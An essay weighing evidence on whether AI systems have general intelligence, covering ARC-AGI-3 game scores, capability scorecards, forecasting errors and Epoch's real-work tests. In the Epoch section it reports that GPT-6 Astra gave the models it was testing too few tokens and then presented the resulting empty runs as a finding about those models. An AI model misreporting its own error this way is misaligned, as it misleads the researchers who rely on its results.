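In a Nature comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) concluded that by reasonable standards machines already have general intelligence. They assume that people have it, and point out that among people it varies and comes in degrees. They also criticise sceptics who respond to each success by predicting that machines will fail at something just beyond their current abilities. They argue that this is dogmatic, because no result could ever count against the prediction. The criticism fits some sceptics well, but not Patel, who said what he was waiting for and would have to change his mind if models began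 to learn whole jobs as new employees do.

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply on the psychologist Gary Marcus's newsletter, objects that much of the case that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arrived rests on benchmarks, which measure particular abilities under controlled conditions. This is a good reason not to rely on any one benchmark, but a weaker reason to doubt a model that does well at many unfamiliar tasks. The reply also says its opponents confuse ever better approximations of intelligence with intelligence itself. That distinction is useful only if a critic can name something the approximation will get wrong.

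Another critic answered that people and language models are not comparable black boxes, because engineers built the models and know that they predict tokens, whereas nobody fully understands the human mind. But the fact that Claude predicts tokens doesn't explain how it added 36 and 59.

### Tasks that only general intelligence could do

If researchers could find a task that only a generally intelligent system can do, success at that task would show that a system is generally intelligent. Computer scientists sometimes call such tasks "AI-complete". But a task does not qualify if even one system without general intelligence can do it, and nobody can be sure that such a system is impossible.

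People usually proposed a task as a test of general intelligence because they couldn't imagine a machine doing it without general intelligence, as Hofstadter did with unbeatable chess and Bar-Hillel with translation. They were also generalising from humans. Chollet noted that in humans, skill at chess is a sign of wider abilities.

The task a machine performs is often narrower than the one people had in mind. Hofstadter pictured a chess opponent who might get bored and want to talk about poetry, but Deep Blue only had to make legal moves within the time limit. Microsoft's claim of human parity in translation was based on single sentences. Someone has to decide a test's format, length and scoring before running it, and developers can then build a system for exactly that test.

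Turing's conversation test is much harder to reduce to a narrow task, because the interrogator can bring up anything. Chen and colleagues say that a language model passed a version of it in March 2025. Some people conclude that the test must be bad, since the model wasn't generally intelligent. That reasoning was sound for Deep Blue, because anyone could check that the machine only played chess. But whether a model that can discuss nearly any subject is generally intelligent is the question in dispute, so people who discredit the test this way need separate evidence that the model isn't. They could find some in how the test was run, since a few minutes with an untrained interrogator is a much easier test than a whole day with an expert.

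### Games without instructions

Researchers can set a task that any general intelligence should be able to do, instead of looking for one that only general intelligence can do. A system that fails the task is not generally intelligent, but passing may not require general intelligence. The ARC tests, which began with puzzles that Chollet designed in 2019, work this way.

In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees pairs of examples and has to find the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the third version, which consists of simple turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The games avoid language and knowledge of the world. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reported in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* that it tried its 135 games on 458 people. People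 could solve all of the games, and the foundation called the results a "receipt" showing that AGI had not arrived.

The leading models all scored below 1% when the games came out in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The scoring squares a model's efficiency relative to people, so a model that finishes a level in twice as many actions as the human baseline gets a quarter of the credit, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A model could therefore solve some levels inefficiently and still score very low. The 100% for people means that they could solve every game, not that they would all have got full marks on this scale.

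Six months later the games were no longer hard for the best models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists these scores, among others:

| Model (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (July) | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| GPT-6 (September) | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (September) | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Inkling 2 Small (November) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
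| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 (November) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, score almost the same on the puzzles but about 70 points apart on the games. Puzzle scores evidently did little to predict game scores, although both tests are supposed to measure how well a system copes with something new. This may be because developers had known the puzzle format for years. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had already warned of new forms of contamination.

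ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* examines the September result. The foundation had expected that even models able to finish the games would still need more actions than people. Yet at one setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It worked out the rules of each game and wrote them down in its own shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of moves. These notes suggest that it was not relying on blind trial and error.

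The score depended heavily on what the model could keep from one step to the next. Its best score was 62.7% in the standard set-up, where it could keep only its written notes. When it could also keep its hidden reasoning, with long histories condensed, it reached 99.9%. The foundation began reporting both set-ups only after this, so some of the apparent leap since March may come from the change in conditions, though even 62.7% is a very large improvement on less than 1%.

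How efficient the model was also depends on what one counts. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $139 a game even if it covered all 135 games. The human testers cost about $13 for each game they attempted. Counting actions also leaves out what the model learned before the game began, which Chollet's definition of intelligence takes into account.

ARC Prize did not declare that AGI had arrived. It had said when the games came out that a perfect score would not prove this, so it did not change its standard afterwards. It notes that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of life, and it is now considering how to test open-ended innovation. But the series is meant to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, and each new test concentrates on what the latest models do badly. A low score on a newly released ARC test is therefore partly due to the designers'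 choices, and is a poor measure of the whole gap.

### Adding up abilities

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They derived ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists developed from human test results, and adapted human tests to measure them. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, so a system that scores 100 is AGI.

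| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The scorecard prevents one kind of goalpost-moving, in which people quietly drop an ability such as mathematics from the list once machines are good at it. The list also comes from research on people, so it was not designed to suit a particular machine.

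The total is harder to interpret, because a system with full marks for nine abilities and zero for the tenth would score 90% but fail at any job that needs the tenth. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. An assistant with that profile could draft an excellent letter to a client and not remember the client the following week. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) asks whether a system that can't retain anything new between sessions deserves to be called generally intelligent, whatever its other scores.

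*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes replacing the ordinary average with a score that penalises uneven profiles, which lowers GPT-5 from 57% to about 24%. The simplest such score is the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. Nine scores of 100% and one of 1% have an ordinary average of about 90% but a geometric mean of 63%. If the last score is zero, so is the geometric mean. Penalising unevenness comes closer to how jobs work, but it can be too harsh, because a system may have a way round its weakness. Reynolds writes that models "fake persistence" by rereading very long records or looking things up. People with poor memories also keep notebooks, and whether that counts as faking depends on whether the notebook is good enough for the job.

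The choice of weights matters as well. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same psychological theory but gives half of the total to sensory and motor skills:

generality = 0.5 × (average of the cognitive scores) + 0.5 × (sensory and motor score)

If a scorecard gives cognitive abilities half the weight, a program with perfect cognitive scores and zeros for the rest would get 50%. On Hendrycks's scorecard, which includes sight and hearing but not movement, a program could get 100% without being able to pick up a cup. Both sets of weights reflect decisions about which abilities to care about rather than discoveries about intelligence, so the separate scores are more informative than the total.

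Averages over tasks have the same weakness. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on two- to four-hour research tasks rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. But success rates for different types of work ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that runs finished models. A manager deciding which work to give an agent would need the rate for each type.

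### Have people been expecting too little?

If people discount what machines can do once they know how it works, they might underestimate future progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts’ forecasts were more accurate but still too low. Only the heads of AI companies overestimated progress, by a small amount.

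Todd was among the forecasters who underestimated AI progress. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, by the end of 2026. Models had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054, but the proof for Navier–Stokes, one of those problems, came in 2026.

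Some forecasts did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On a test of computer use, forecasters expected 60% and models scored 72.6%. Todd notes that forecasters were also right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output so far.

Todd gives several reasons for his mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he had assumed it might slow down again. He had also misread percentages. When a score doubles at a steady rate, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%. Another of his reasons resembles the discount. He had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027, partly because he thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. He had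 underestimated how strongly success at the first indicates ability at the second. But he doesn't attribute any of these mistakes to knowing how the models work.

AI experts underestimated progress less than the public did, even though they know more about how the systems work. This also makes it harder to blame the underestimates on people discounting capabilities once they understand them. Perhaps the experts discounted the machines' successes too but made up for it by following the research more closely.

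In Epoch AI's tests on real work, however, models still fall short of what the research group expects of its employees. Epoch gives models tasks from its own staff's work and marks the results as it would an employee's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six models met the staff standard on any task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, in which the best two models met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would still have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

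People who relied only on benchmarks would probably have expected better. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks favour well-defined tasks that a computer can mark, and that forecasts based on them greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. Todd and Naam can both be right. Models improved on benchmarks faster than nearly everyone expected, but their scores overstate how well they do a job.

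Epoch's result has its own bias. Hong and colleagues removed a chart-making task from the tests because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. This makes sense for a group that wants to know what is left to automate. But if testers remove every task a model can do, "no model met the standard on any task" will stay true for as long as any tasks remain, however much models improve. Michie's 1971 definition of AI as the problems computers can't yet solve properly has the same effect. A record of progress should include solved tasks.

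Todd's scoring and Epoch's tests don't compare people who have had a system explained to them with people who haven't, so they can't show whether the discount has made anyone's judgement less accurate.

### Setting the test beforehand

If assessors decide what would count as success before they see the result, they can avoid both discounting a capability once it is explained and being too easily impressed. The choice of standard matters because the same model can meet one and fail another. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72% on the ARC games but did not meet Epoch's standard for its staff. Ethan Mollick, a business school professor, called it "almost" AGI in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. His standard was matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, which excludes physical work and most whole jobs.

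Assessors should also decide in advance which methods are allowed. GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on the games, depending on one rule about what it could remember. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), Hendrycks's scorecard doesn't state whether a system may wait for a person to prompt it at each step. Assessors should forbid a method only if it would fail in the situations they care about, not because they understand how it works.

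The next step is to change the task and test again. In the example of 1,000 machines, 280 pass the first test, of which 100 have general ability and 180 have only a narrow method, so the probability that a machine that passed has general ability is about 36%. If general ability still works on the changed task but the narrow method works only one time in twenty, all 100 machines with general ability pass again, as do about 9 of the other 180. The probability that a machine that passed both tests has general ability is then 100/109, or about 92%. If developers had foreseen the changes and extended the narrow method to work nine times in ten, 162 of the 180 would pass again, and the probability would be only 38%.

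A changed task is therefore informative only if nobody has prepared for it, which is hard to arrange. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console, and he could find no public instructions for doing this. The model read the code of the apps that control the keyboard and wrote six games for it, which worked the first time. One such request proves little, but assessors could collect hundreds from people with unusual equipment and problems, and give the same requests to human experts.

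*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a stricter test of research ability. Epoch chose a training technique that people had recently invented and the models had not been exposed to, then asked AI agents to invent something that would improve performance as much. The agents could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. The best agent achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. Because Epoch had fixed the target beforehand, admirers and sceptics could not argue afterwards about whether 15% was a success. But two newer models had already been exposed to the technique, so Epoch will need a different one to test their successors fairly.

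Some tests will turn out to be faulty, and assessors will then have to change the standard. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* treats such changes as legitimate if assessors declare them openly. They could also test the new standard on well-educated adults and older systems. If many of the adults would fail, the standard is probably too high, and if Deep Blue would pass, it is too low.
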